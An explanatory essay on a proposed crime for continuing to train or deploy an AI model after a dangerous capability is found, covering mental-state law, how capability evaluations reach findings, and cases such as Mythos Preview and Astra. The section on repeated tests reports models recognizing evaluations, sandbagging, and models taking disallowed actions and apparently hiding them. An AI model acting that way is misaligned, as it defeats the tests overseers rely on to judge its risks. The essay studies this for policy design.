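# Offenses for continuing AI training or deployment after a dangerous capability is found

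## The offense and the problem it is meant to solve

A post-finding offense is the crime of continuing to train, use or release an AI model, or failing to take required steps, after someone has found a listed dangerous capability in it. No known law takes exactly this form. The idea responds to the fact that developers often learn what a model can do only by building and testing it, so a law that punishes them for what they built may punish bad luck.

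### Training, deployment and testing

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a general-purpose model in stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. Developers usually alternate between refining and testing until the model meets their specification. Both stages adjust the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has the weights can run or modify the model.

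Deployment means putting a model to use, either internally, where only the developer's own staff use it, or externally, where customers or the public do. A developer that releases a model can keep the weights and offer access over the internet, or publish the weights for anyone to download. A company can stop any one of these activities and continue the others, so a crime of "continuing" has to specify which ones it covers.

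A dangerous capability is something a model can do that a law or a company's safety framework lists as a severe risk. Examples from Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, include enabling a non-expert to make a new biological weapon, and evading human control through deception. A capability evaluation is a test, or set of tests, meant to show whether a model has such a capability. In spring 2026, for example, Britain's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview network access and directed it to attack vulnerable networks. The model carried out multi-stage attacks. Two years earlier, the best available models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. (How far anyone can rely on such tests is a separate question.)

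Several companies have already made commitments that depend on test results. Under the version of Meta's framework that Bengio and colleagues summarize, the company does not release a model that reaches its "high" risk threshold, and stops developing one that reaches "critical". OpenAI's framework also calls for halting further development at its own "critical" level until specified safeguards are in place. These are company policies, and a post-finding offense would add a criminal penalty for breaking a similar commitment.

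### Conduct and fault

Serious crimes usually have a conduct element (*actus reus*), what the person must do or fail to do, and a mental element (*mens rea*), the state of mind the crime requires. The *Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute's template for criminal statutes, recognizes four levels of fault. Open Casebook's teaching text *MPC culpability definitions* ranks them from most to least culpable: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

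Suppose an engineer is charged with creating a weapons-capable model. The engineer acted purposely if that was the aim, and knowingly if aware that the result was practically certain. The engineer acted recklessly if they consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk of that result, in a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. The engineer acted negligently if they failed to notice such a risk but should have.

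The Code requires some level of fault for every material element of a crime, which makes AI cases difficult. A prosecutor will have no trouble proving that a developer trained a frontier model deliberately, but proving what the developer knew about the capability is much harder.

### Three ways to write the crime

A legislature could make it a crime to exceed a compute limit. Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the 3×10^24 used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Monitoring would begin at 10^22 FLOP, which would take 16 high-end chips about a week, so hobbyists would not reach it by accident. Developers can calculate a run's compute before starting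 it, so they would have about as clear a warning as criminal law ever gives.

Compute is only a proxy for danger. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites recent studies in which models with similar training compute differed widely in performance, because post-training often draws out latent abilities. A compute limit will therefore cover some harmless large models and miss some dangerous small ones.

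Alternatively, the law could forbid producing the capability itself. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would impose a ban of this kind, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Such a ban directly targets the capability people fear, but a developer may not learn that it has committed the crime until the test results come back.

Under the post-finding offense, criminal liability depends on what people do after they are told about a dangerous capability, and the emergence of the capability is not itself a crime.

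### The argument for waiting until the finding

The argument has three premises, and they are not equally secure.

*Developers often cannot predict capabilities.* Bengio and colleagues report that developers cannot always predict what behaviors will emerge when they train new models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) went further in a submission to the US Commerce Department, saying that no method reliably determines a system's capabilities before training, or even rules capabilities out afterwards. A model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as developers add computation and data, but particular skills improve less predictably. Anderljung and colleagues list modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi among the abilities that appeared suddenly in larger models, though they note that researchers dispute how to interpret these jumps.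 In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

The most awkward finding for criminal law is that chance can affect which abilities a model learns. Training starts from random numbers, and *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes earlier work in which models of the same size either solved a task reliably or failed it entirely, depending on those numbers. In the paper's own experiments, which followed language models of five sizes with ten random starts for each, some abilities also arrived abruptly and at random during training. If dangerous capabilities behave this way, two companies could run the same program on the same data and only one of them would commit a production crime. It is uncertain whether they do, partly because the largest model in the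 experiments had 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Some evidence suggests that capabilities can be forecast. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models with identical settings and watched for an internal component that forms before a certain pattern-copying ability. The time at which the component formed predicted the order in which the models would acquire the ability almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.977), with a median lead of about 15% of training. So far the method covers only small models and abilities with known precursors. If it scaled up, it would weaken the claim that capabilities come without warning, but it would do little to support the production crime, because the forecast would arrive after the developer had started training. A legislature could also count a good enough forecast as a finding.

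*Serious crimes should require fault and fair warning.* *Default Culpability Requirements* (2020) quotes the legal scholar Susan Pilcher, who describes a person with a guilty mind in early criminal law as someone who "had consciously made a choice" that deserved moral blame. Fair warning means that people should be able to tell beforehand what the law forbids. The *Model Penal Code* therefore gives a defense to people who believed their conduct was lawful if they did not know of the statute and it had not been published or otherwise made reasonably available.

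A production crime with a published list of capabilities would satisfy that rule, but a developer who reads the list still cannot tell whether the next run will produce something on it. Adding a requirement of knowledge does not help much. In a production crime the capability is a *result* of the conduct, and under the Code a person knows of a result only when aware that it is practically certain to follow. Hardly any developer will have that certainty in advance. A production crime that requires knowledge would therefore apply to almost nobody until the test results came in. From then on it would work much like the post-finding offense, in which the finding is an existing *circumstance* and simple awareness of it is enough.

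One can reject this premise, because the law sometimes imposes strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault. The Code allows it for minor violations and under other statutes that are plainly meant to impose it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes strict liability offenses for developers in cases of public harm and systemic risk, so that the unpredictability of AI agents does not leave a "responsibility gap" in which nobody is held responsible for a crime. The proposal is easier to accept for fining a company than for imprisoning an engineer. It also concerns harm, and a model that has just finished training may not have hurt anyone.

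*A developer that continues after a finding chooses to do so despite a warning.* This is the strongest of the three, and ordinary criminal cases support it. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a practitioner's guide, suggests that the unpredictability of generative AI "arguably shields" developers from crimes that require knowledge, but that they may be liable if they disregard specific warnings. One of its examples is Marjorie Knoller, whose dogs killed a neighbor in San Francisco after about 30 earlier incidents and repeated advice to muzzle them. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder. The California Supreme Court, reviewing that charge, held that it required awareness of endangering another person's life.

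A prior warning does not guarantee a conviction, however. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto fuel-tank fire, arguing that executives had known of the design flaw and put cost first. The jury had to judge for itself whether the company's response was bad enough to be reckless, and it acquitted. A post-finding offense is appealing partly because the statute would settle in advance which warning counts and what people must do about it. The offense would also apply before anyone had died.

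Anthropic faced this kind of choice in April 2026. According to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the company was most worried in internal testing by Mythos Preview's ability to turn software flaws into working parts of an attack and then chain them into a complete one. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that the company refused to release the model publicly until safeguards existed, and gave a preview to a handpicked group of technology and security firms. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic also published a 244-page account of the model, the first time it had done so without putting the model on sale.

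The people who made these decisions had the test results. But giving the model to selected firms is still deployment after a finding, so a flat ban would have made that cautious choice a crime. Any workable version of the offense needs a way to authorize some continued use.

### The reckless start

The main objection is that the offense lets the worst decision go unpunished. A laboratory could suspect that its next model will help people make weapons, train it anyway with poor security, and stop as soon as a test comes back positive. Thieves could have copied the weights before the test, and Anderljung and colleagues point out that theft is feasible before deployment. Even if starting the run was the culpable act, the laboratory would not have committed this offense, because it covers only conduct after the finding.

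The usual reply is that a separate offense can cover starting a training run. One option is licensing, which Anderljung and colleagues consider for deployment and potentially for development. Starting a large run without a license would be a crime, and courts would not need to decide what anyone could have predicted. The other option is a recklessness offense, which would punish starting a run in conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it will produce a listed capability. This offense would apply whether or not the capability appears, so guilt would no longer depend on the random numbers used to start training.

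Recklessness would be hard to prove, since a defendant could cite the evidence above that capabilities are unpredictable. That defense should weaken with time, because a company whose last model could break into networks cannot easily claim surprise when a larger successor can do the same. The reply works, but a legislature that enacted only the post-finding offense would not cover companies that recklessly start training.

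### A specimen statute

The following text is invented, and no legislature is considering it. A person commits an offense if all six elements are present:

1. The person is a covered developer, meaning a company that trains models above a set amount of compute, or an individual there with authority over the training, use or release of the model.
2. The capability in question appears on a published list of dangerous capabilities.
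3. There is a finding that the model has this capability, in the form of a positive capability evaluation, a formal determination by the company or a decision by the responsible public authority.
4. The person knows of the finding.
5. With that knowledge, the person continues to train the model, uses it or releases it, or fails to take a step that the law requires after a finding.
6. The public authority has not authorized the conduct.

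The compute threshold in element 1 only determines who is subject to the law. Compute is a crude measure of danger, but that does less harm here than in a compute-limit offense, because crossing the threshold is not a crime.

### An invented case

A single hypothetical case tests these elements. A covered developer trains and releases a model on the following schedule, without authorization at any stage.

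| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | Training starts |
| Day 40 | A test of the unfinished model is positive for a listed capability |
| Day 43 | The report of the test reaches the responsible executive |
| Day 60 | Training ends |
| Day 90 | Internal use starts |
| Day 120 | The company releases the model to the public |
| 14 months after release | An outside researcher finds a second dangerous capability |

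Under a compute limit, the crime would occur on the day the training run exceeded the limit, and the test on day 40 would be irrelevant. If the crime were producing the dangerous capability, it would occur when the capability first appeared. That probably happened before day 40, without anyone at the company knowing, and nobody can say on what date.

The specimen statute criminalizes nothing before day 40. For the next three days, the staff who ran the test may know of the finding, but the executive does not. The executive has the report from day 43, and training continues for another 17 days.

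## What counts as finding a dangerous capability

On day 40 of the invented case, a test comes back positive. Real capability evaluations seldom give a plain yes or no. They produce scores, expert opinions and comparisons with human performance, and someone at the company has to decide whether these show a dangerous capability. A statute has to specify which of these events counts as the finding and how much certainty it requires.

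### From test to conclusion

Testers begin with a threshold, a description of the ability that would be dangerous. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" biological threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. Counterfactual assistance is help beyond what the novices could get without the model, and OpenAI sets that baseline at the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, and Anthropic uses the tools of 2023 as the baseline in its tests. A fixed date matters because if testers compared each model only with its predecessor, a series of small improvements could carry a model past the threshold without any one of them looking alarming.

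Nobody can check such a threshold directly, because that would mean letting novices try to build a weapon, so testers use substitutes such as virology exam questions, planning exercises, and laboratory protocols for published viruses.

Evaluators also have to draw the capability out, which researchers call elicitation. A model that has the ability may still score badly because it refuses to answer, lacks a tool or received a poor prompt. For the Claude Mythos Preview system card (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, Anthropic tested a version without the usual safeguards against harmful requests. It gave the model search tools, reworked prompts after studying failures and reported the highest score from several versions. Elicitation can still fall short. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes its results as a lower bound, since better prompts or further training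 might bring out more. Anthropic (2026) admits in its published policy history that some early evaluations left out basic techniques such as having the model reason step by step.

A score is hard to interpret without a comparison. In one Mythos Preview trial, biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Six had only the internet, ten had the older model Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview. Graders checked for 18 errors, each of which would ruin the procedure. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 errors and the Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6. Mythos Preview therefore helped, but did not meet the threshold Anthropic had set for a notable result, an average below 1.8. Results from groups this small are noisy. People using the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group,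 possibly because they could spread the work over four days instead of three.

Whether a model counts as having a dangerous capability can also depend on the choice of human baseline. On OpenAI's test of unwritten laboratory know-how, every model beat the 80th-percentile PhD expert (63%), but none beat the experts' consensus score (80%). A statute that banned "expert-level" performance would therefore have to specify which expert baseline applies.

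Finally, someone has to judge evidence that may conflict. Mythos Preview passed Anthropic's thresholds on two long virology tasks. It scored 0.574 on a set of virology questions where experts averaged 0.221. Experts who probed the model gave its help a median rating of 2 out of 4, which Anthropic had defined as a meaningful signal that a model could help people make known weapons. But the model fell short of the threshold in the protocol trial, and it could not reliably design DNA fragments that both assembled correctly and evaded commercial screening. Anthropic acknowledges that its conclusions about capabilities increasingly rest on subjective judgment.

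### Four conclusions that a statute could confuse

A company might reach any of these conclusions after testing:

1. The model has the capability.
2. The model probably has the capability.
3. The company cannot rule out that the model has the capability.
4. The risk that remains after safeguards is unacceptable.

"Has", "probably has" and "cannot rule out" describe how strong the evidence is that a model has a dangerous capability. "Cannot rule out" is by far the weakest, and it is more likely to apply when a company has done less testing, because a company that has run no tests cannot rule out any capability.

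Remaining risk depends on a model's safeguards and on who might try to get around them, as well as on its capabilities. A model that clearly has a dangerous capability can still be safe enough to offer behind strong controls. Another model that only might have the capability could be too risky to keep because its weights are easy to steal.

Companies have mostly acted when they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections against theft of the model's weights and against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic stated that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed these protections, and that it might remove them if the model was below the capability threshold. Its policy required them unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

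OpenAI took a similar position in July 2025 on ChatGPT Agent, a model that can browse the web and run code. The company chose to "treat" the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry, while stating that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's Boaz Barak, who could not "say for sure" that the model had this ability but thought that releasing it without safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". AI Lab Watch's analysis *ChatGPT Agent* found that the model performed much like o3, an earlier OpenAI model, but OpenAI reasoned that its previous models were already "on the cusp" and that small gains add up. OpenAI later treated GPT-5 the same way.

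The Mythos Preview decision is harder to classify because Anthropic drew several conclusions about one model. For known chemical and biological weapons, the company found it "hard to be confident" whether the model passed the threshold, which falls short of "probably has", though the evidence was consistent with the model saving even experts substantial time. Anthropic believed that the model did not pass the threshold for novel weapons, and it judged that safeguards made the risk of catastrophe from known weapons "very low but not negligible". Its wording about known weapons became firmer with later models. For Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat the model as having" the capability. For Mythos 5.1, it wrote "we judge that the model has" it, which is the only one of these statements that is a finding in the ordinary sense.

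At the time of the Mythos Preview case, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons was whether a model could "significantly help" certain threat actors. Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading, many models already met this threshold by making people more productive. It said it had meant something narrower, and in May 2026 it rewrote the threshold to cover models that could replace scarce, world-class expertise. This should worry anyone drafting a statute, because a company can reinterpret its own policy, but prosecutors could hold defendants to a statute's literal words.

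The list also has no threshold for cyberattacks. The four thresholds in Anthropic's current policy cover known weapons, novel weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and automated research. Yet Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability. An offense based on this list would not have covered that ability.

### How the wording changes the date

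OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level. One way to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also told the US administration that it would delay the model's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

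On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On August 28, the company restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. Four days later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the threshold. Among other things, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI also judged in that statement that its safeguards minimized the risk of severe harm enough for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on September 3.

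Suppose it had been an offense to continue training or deployment after a finding. If a finding required a conclusion that the model *has* the capability, the August 28 restart came before the finding and would have been lawful. If "cannot rule out" was enough, the restart came three weeks after the finding. The statute would also have to specify whether a finding about Astra covers training its future versions. The public release came after the finding under either definition, so its legality would have depended on whether the law allowed release with OpenAI's safeguards.

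OpenAI's 2025 framework cannot replace a statutory definition. The halt at the Critical level ends once the company specifies adequate safeguards, so the duty to stop depends partly on OpenAI's own progress in specifying them. Companies can also change such rules while applying them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in mid-August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework before it had reached its final conclusion about Astra.

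Both companies are also putting more weight on remaining risk. Anthropic still has to address whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it may analyze the question in less detail when it already has the necessary safeguards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This may be a better way to manage risk, since the company must argue that continuing is safe. But it suits a post-finding offense badly, because a company that never has to decide whether a capability is present may never produce a finding.

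### What a positive test is worth

The positive test on day 40 looks like strong evidence until one counts the false alarms. Suppose that 10% of models like this one have the listed capability (the prior). The test detects the capability in 80% of the models that have it (the sensitivity), and wrongly reports it in 10% of those that do not (the false-positive rate). Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the capability is present after one positive:

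$$P = \frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.10} \approx 0.47$$

It may be easier to picture 1,000 such models, 100 with the capability and 900 without it.

| Test results | Models with the capability | Models without it | Probability that the capability is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Two independent positives | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| One positive and one independent negative | 16 | 81 | 16% |
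| One negative | 20 | 810 | 2% |

After one positive evaluation, the model is slightly more likely than not to lack the capability. That evidence would not meet the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not", let alone proof beyond reasonable doubt. Yet the specimen statute counts a positive evaluation as a finding, so an executive who reads the report on day 43 and continues training could go to prison even though the model probably lacks the capability.

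A positive test result, even one that may be false, can justify requiring a short pause and a second test, because that burden is small compared with the harm from a weapon of mass destruction. People should leave a building when the fire alarm rings for the same reason, even though most alarms are false. This reasoning is much less convincing as grounds for imprisoning someone who ignored the result. If the legislature wants severe penalties, it should also require the prosecution to prove that the capability was really there.

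The result depends heavily on the prior. With a prior of 1%, one positive test raises the probability that the model has the capability to only about 7%; with a prior of 50%, the probability rises to about 89%. OpenAI in effect argued for a high prior for ChatGPT Agent, because earlier models had come close to the threshold. A court would have to accept that the same score can be weak evidence of a dangerous capability in one model and strong evidence of it in another.

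Real error rates are also hard to estimate, since testers would need a set of models whose capabilities they already knew. The rates probably differ between fields. When a model produces a working attack on a browser, a false positive is unlikely. With a false-positive rate of 1% and the other numbers unchanged, a single positive result means the model has about a 90% chance of having the capability. Biological testing relies on substitutes for the real task, so a high score is less conclusive.

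### Repeated tests and models that recognize them

The 88% figure holds only if the two tests' errors are independent. Tests often share questions, prompts, tools and graders, so whatever caused an error in the first may cause one in the second. Suppose a harmless model with one false positive has a 50% chance of another, instead of 10%. Two positives then give a probability of about 59%. If the second test repeats every error of the first, the probability stays at 47% however often the company runs it.

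Contamination is a common mistake that several tests can share. The model finds or already knows the answers, so it gets a high score without using the ability that the test is meant to measure. ChatGPT Agent could look up answers online. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of exploit development, but OpenAI was concerned about contamination. It built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra still far outperformed its predecessor. A second test of this kind is stronger evidence than a rerun because it removes a specific reason to doubt the first. Reruns can even create false confidence. OpenAI warns that its error margins can be too narrow when a test has few problems, because they reflect variation between attempts at the same problem but not all the variation between problems.

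Negative results can also mislead, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real-world deployment. In its current policy, Anthropic anticipates models that can "detect and manipulate testing". In the Mythos Preview system card, the company described rare cases in which models took clearly disallowed actions, and even rarer cases in which they seemed to hide those actions deliberately. It had also discovered oversights late in its evaluations that put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability than it used to be, though none of this shows that Mythos Preview concealed a weapons capability.

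In the invented case, one negative result lowers the chance that the model has the capability from 10% to about 2%. If the model can recognize tests and this cuts sensitivity from 80% to 40%, the chance after a negative result is about 7%. If sensitivity falls to 10%, the same as the false-positive rate, the test has no value and the chance stays at 10%. More tests may not help, since a model that recognizes one may recognize the next.

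Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. OpenAI's framework calls for elicitation methods that overcome it, or for a "conservative upper bound" on the model's true ability. That is sensible engineering, but an upper bound is an assumption about what the model might do and cannot by itself prove that the model has the capability. A later negative result also should not automatically cancel an earlier finding. After one positive result and one independent negative, the probability that the model has the capability is still 16%, which is higher than the company's estimate before any testing.

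### Scores, signatures and outside reports

A raw score gives the clearest warning, because the law could name a test and a limit, and everyone would know on which day a model exceeded it. But the limit would be arbitrary. On one of Anthropic's virology tasks, the limit was 0.80. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.79, a gap too small to justify treating only one model's developer as a criminal. Old limits also stop being informative. Every model in OpenAI's virology troubleshooting test, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40%. A developer could also get under a legal limit just by changing the test. When OpenAI replaced its set of hacking challenges, models scored roughly 30–50% lower on the new one.

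A signed determination lets the company weigh all the evidence, and gives a court a name, a date and a set of reasons. Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about the risk assessment and any deployment or development that depends on it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the leadership can approve or reject. In both cases, the company making the decision has a financial interest in the answer. If a determination counts only when it says "we judge that the model has the capability", lawyers will advise companies to write "we treat the model as if it did" instead. If the second wording also counts, the law will punish companies for taking precautions under uncertainty, and they may stop taking them. A company could also avoid having to decide whether a model has the capability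 by deliberately running weak tests.

Outside evaluators have less reason to prefer a convenient answer, and they can challenge the company's reasoning. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer, pointed out that Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.1 and novel weapons depended mostly on the model's failures in exercises with human testers. In another case, tests by the evaluator METR were consistent with Anthropic's view that Mythos 5 was still much worse at AI research than the company's human engineers.

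An evaluator's results depend on the access it gets. When the biosecurity group SecureBio tested ChatGPT Agent through the ordinary ChatGPT platform, the product apparently changed partway through. The model began answering after one short reasoning step instead of a long series of searches and calculations, and on some tests it scored lower than o3. A statute that relied on those scores would have treated a product fault as a lack of capability.

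Outside assessors are getting better access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes on-site work by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, with rules for scope, disputes and publication. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review when both a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the company has significantly redacted its public risk report. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from its board, can also request a review of all or part of a report. Reviewers assess the report and need not run their own tests. Anthropic notes that no well-established organizations or procedures exist for this kind of review.

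In the invented case, whether and when a finding occurs depends on which of these triggers the law uses. If a raw score is enough, the finding occurs on day 40. If the law requires a signed determination, there is no finding, because the executive receives the report but signs nothing. If it requires an outside evaluator's report, there is no finding before release, because nobody outside the company has tested the model.

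Combining them would work better than choosing one. A positive test or an adverse outside report could give the company, say, 14 days to test again by a different method and sign one of the conclusions about the model's capability, as worded in the statute. Missing the deadline would count as a finding. In the invented case, the signature would be due on day 54, six days before training ends. If the company signed "has" or "probably has", continuing would be an offense, subject to proof of what the accused knew. If it signed "cannot rule out", it would have to maintain safeguards and keep testing, but no one would face prison for continuing.

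## When a test result becomes knowledge, and whose knowledge counts

A signed conclusion shows what a company decided about its model, but not what any one person there knew. Under the specimen statute, a person commits the offense only if they know of the finding. At a large developer, the person who reads the test scores usually lacks the authority to stop the training run, and whoever has it may not have seen the scores.

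### How sure a person has to be

People are rarely certain about a model's abilities, but the *Model Penal Code* does not require certainty. Under section 2.02, when a crime requires knowledge of a particular fact, a person who is aware of a "high probability" that the fact exists has that knowledge "unless he actually believes that it does not exist". The Code does not set a percentage for "high probability".

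Suppose the fact in question is that the model has the dangerous capability. In the earlier calculation, the probability of this was 47% after one positive test and 88% after two independent ones. An executive who understood the 47% figure could hardly be called aware of a high probability, but at 88% a jury could reasonably find that the executive knew.

But the jury would have to decide what the executive thought, and a statistician's calculation at trial cannot settle that. An executive who had read both reports, but believed that the second test shared all the flaws of the first, might have put the chance at about half. Someone with no training in statistics might feel almost certain after a single positive result. It is also unclear whether a person can be "aware" of a high probability that the evidence does not support.

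Continuing at 47% could still be reckless, since a risk can be substantial even when its probability is below 50%. Whether the risk is also unjustifiable depends partly on the reason for taking it. A developer could easily defend continuing for a day while staff save their work and prepare a second test, but not continuing for 17 days to meet a launch date.

An executive who read the report and noticed no risk, when a reasonable executive would have, is at most negligent. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes an argument that punishing negligence may give people a reason to take more care, but that negligence should not generally be enough for specific crimes. That seems right here too, because otherwise people could be imprisoned for misreading technical documents.

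States that borrowed from the Code disagree about the high-probability rule. Missouri left it out, and a Missouri court remarked in *State v. Nations* (reproduced by Open Casebook) that the rule sounds more like a definition of recklessness than of knowledge. New Jersey included it in its main definition of acting knowingly (*2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes*). An executive with two positive reports might therefore know of the capability under New Jersey law but not under Missouri law, so a statute on AI should include its own definition of knowledge.

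It should also specify the mental element for each part of the crime, because the Code's default rules could surprise the drafters. If a statute omits the mental element, recklessness is enough, and an executive could be guilty at 47%. If the word "knowingly" appears once, it normally applies to every material element. Prosecutors might then have to prove that the executive knew both about the finding and that the public authority had not authorized the conduct.

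### What the person has to know

The accused should at least have to know that the result was positive for a listed capability, not just what the score was. A finance director who saw "0.81" on a slide about the virology task where Anthropic's limit was 0.80 might have no idea that the number mattered.

The specimen statute requires knowledge of the finding, which is much easier to prove than knowledge of the capability. Anyone who reads the report on day 43 knows that a test was positive, however likely the test was to be right. Sometimes executives announce the result themselves. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman had said a new OpenAI coding model was the first to reach the company's "high" risk category for cybersecurity. Such a statement proves that a chief executive knows of the classification, but not how likely the executive thought the model was to be capable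 of causing serious harm.

The specimen statute could imprison someone over a false alarm, so it would be better to split it into two offenses. Someone who knew of the finding would commit a minor offense by failing to pause, retest or report. The serious offense would require proof that the model had the capability and that the accused knew it. An executive who signed a statement that the model "has" the capability would have admitted that knowledge in writing, whereas signing "probably has" would admit only that the capability was more likely than not, which may fall short of a high probability.

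The offense should not also require that the accused believed the capability was dangerous. The legislature decides which capabilities are dangerous when it writes the list. An executive who sincerely thinks virology advice is harmless because novices lack laboratory skills should make that argument to legislators before they pass the law.

Whether a defendant must also know the law could depend on whether the statute uses "knowingly" or "willfully." Under the Code, ignorance of a criminal prohibition is normally no defense, and a person who acts knowingly also acts "willfully" unless the statute requires more. Federal courts have sometimes required more. In the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case about unreported cash withdrawals, "willfully" required proof that the defendant knew of the reporting rules and specifically intended to break the law. If a post-finding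 offense used "willfully," an executive might escape conviction because a lawyer had wrongly advised that internal use did not count as use, so "knowingly" is the safer choice.

The Code protects people who reasonably rely on official permission that later turns out to be invalid, though they have to prove that defense. An AI developer should have the same protection if a public authority approves continued training and a court later decides that the authority had no power to approve it.

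### Knowledge and conduct at the same time

If a crime requires knowledge, the person must know the relevant fact at the time of the conduct. The Code defines conduct as an act or omission together with "its accompanying state of mind", and lawyers call this requirement coincidence, or concurrence. In the invented case, the executive learns of the finding on day 43, and therefore has that knowledge during the last 17 days of training, the internal use from day 90 and the release on day 120. Learning of the finding then does not make the first 43 days of training a knowing act, even though the model may have had the capability for much of that time.

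The executive also needs time to react, since training will still be running a minute after the report arrives. Under the Code's rule on possession, someone who discovers an illegal object in their control does not commit an act of possession until they have had enough time to get rid of it. A developer could similarly have a short period to halt a run in an orderly way.

A further difficulty is that the executive's knowledge on day 120 comes from a day-40 test of an unfinished model, and 20 more days of training could have strengthened or weakened the capability. The law could reasonably treat a finding as covering later versions of the same model until new tests justify withdrawing it. Otherwise, a company could make its knowledge out of date simply by continuing to train.

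Later behavior can still be evidence of what people knew earlier. The last withdrawal in the Bank of New England case was in July 1984. Investigators told the bank in August that such withdrawals were reportable, but it filed no reports until May 1985, after receiving a grand jury subpoena. The First Circuit let jurors consider that delay when deciding the bank's state of mind at the time of the charged violations. A prosecutor could similarly use an AI company's reaction to a report, such as its executives' lack of surprise, as evidence of what they already knew.

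### An honest belief that the test was wrong

Suppose the executive reads the report on day 43 and concludes that the test was contaminated because the model had found the answers online. If the executive actually believes that the model lacks the capability, the Code's high-probability rule does not apply, and the executive does not count as knowing of the capability. The belief does not have to be reasonable. Elsewhere, the Code defines a "reasonable belief" as one that a person is not reckless or negligent in holding, but the exception to the high-probability rule requires only that the person "actually believes" the fact does not exist.

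This exception is generous to executives who persuade themselves of whatever suits the launch schedule, since a convenient belief can still be sincere. But it protects only someone who is convinced that the capability is absent. Someone who thinks the test is probably wrong but might be right is aware of a risk and can be reckless in continuing. I expect most real doubts about evaluations to be of this kind.

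An executive's conduct after a positive test can help a jury judge whether they sincerely doubted the result. When OpenAI doubted Astra's perfect score, it built a new test, as people do when they want to know the truth. An executive who dismisses a positive test, orders no second one and quietly tightens security around the weights is acting like someone who believes the result. With two offenses, an executive who disbelieved the test would still have to pause and retest.

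A mistake about *which* capability the test found is a weaker excuse. Under the Code, a mistake does not fully excuse people who would have been guilty of another offense if the facts had been as they believed. An executive who thought a positive biology test concerned hacking could therefore still be guilty, provided both capabilities were on the list.

### The executive whom nobody told

Between day 40 and day 43, the executive could stop the training run but has no reason to. The specimen statute does not apply to the executive, because they do not know of the finding. American food and drug law is stricter.

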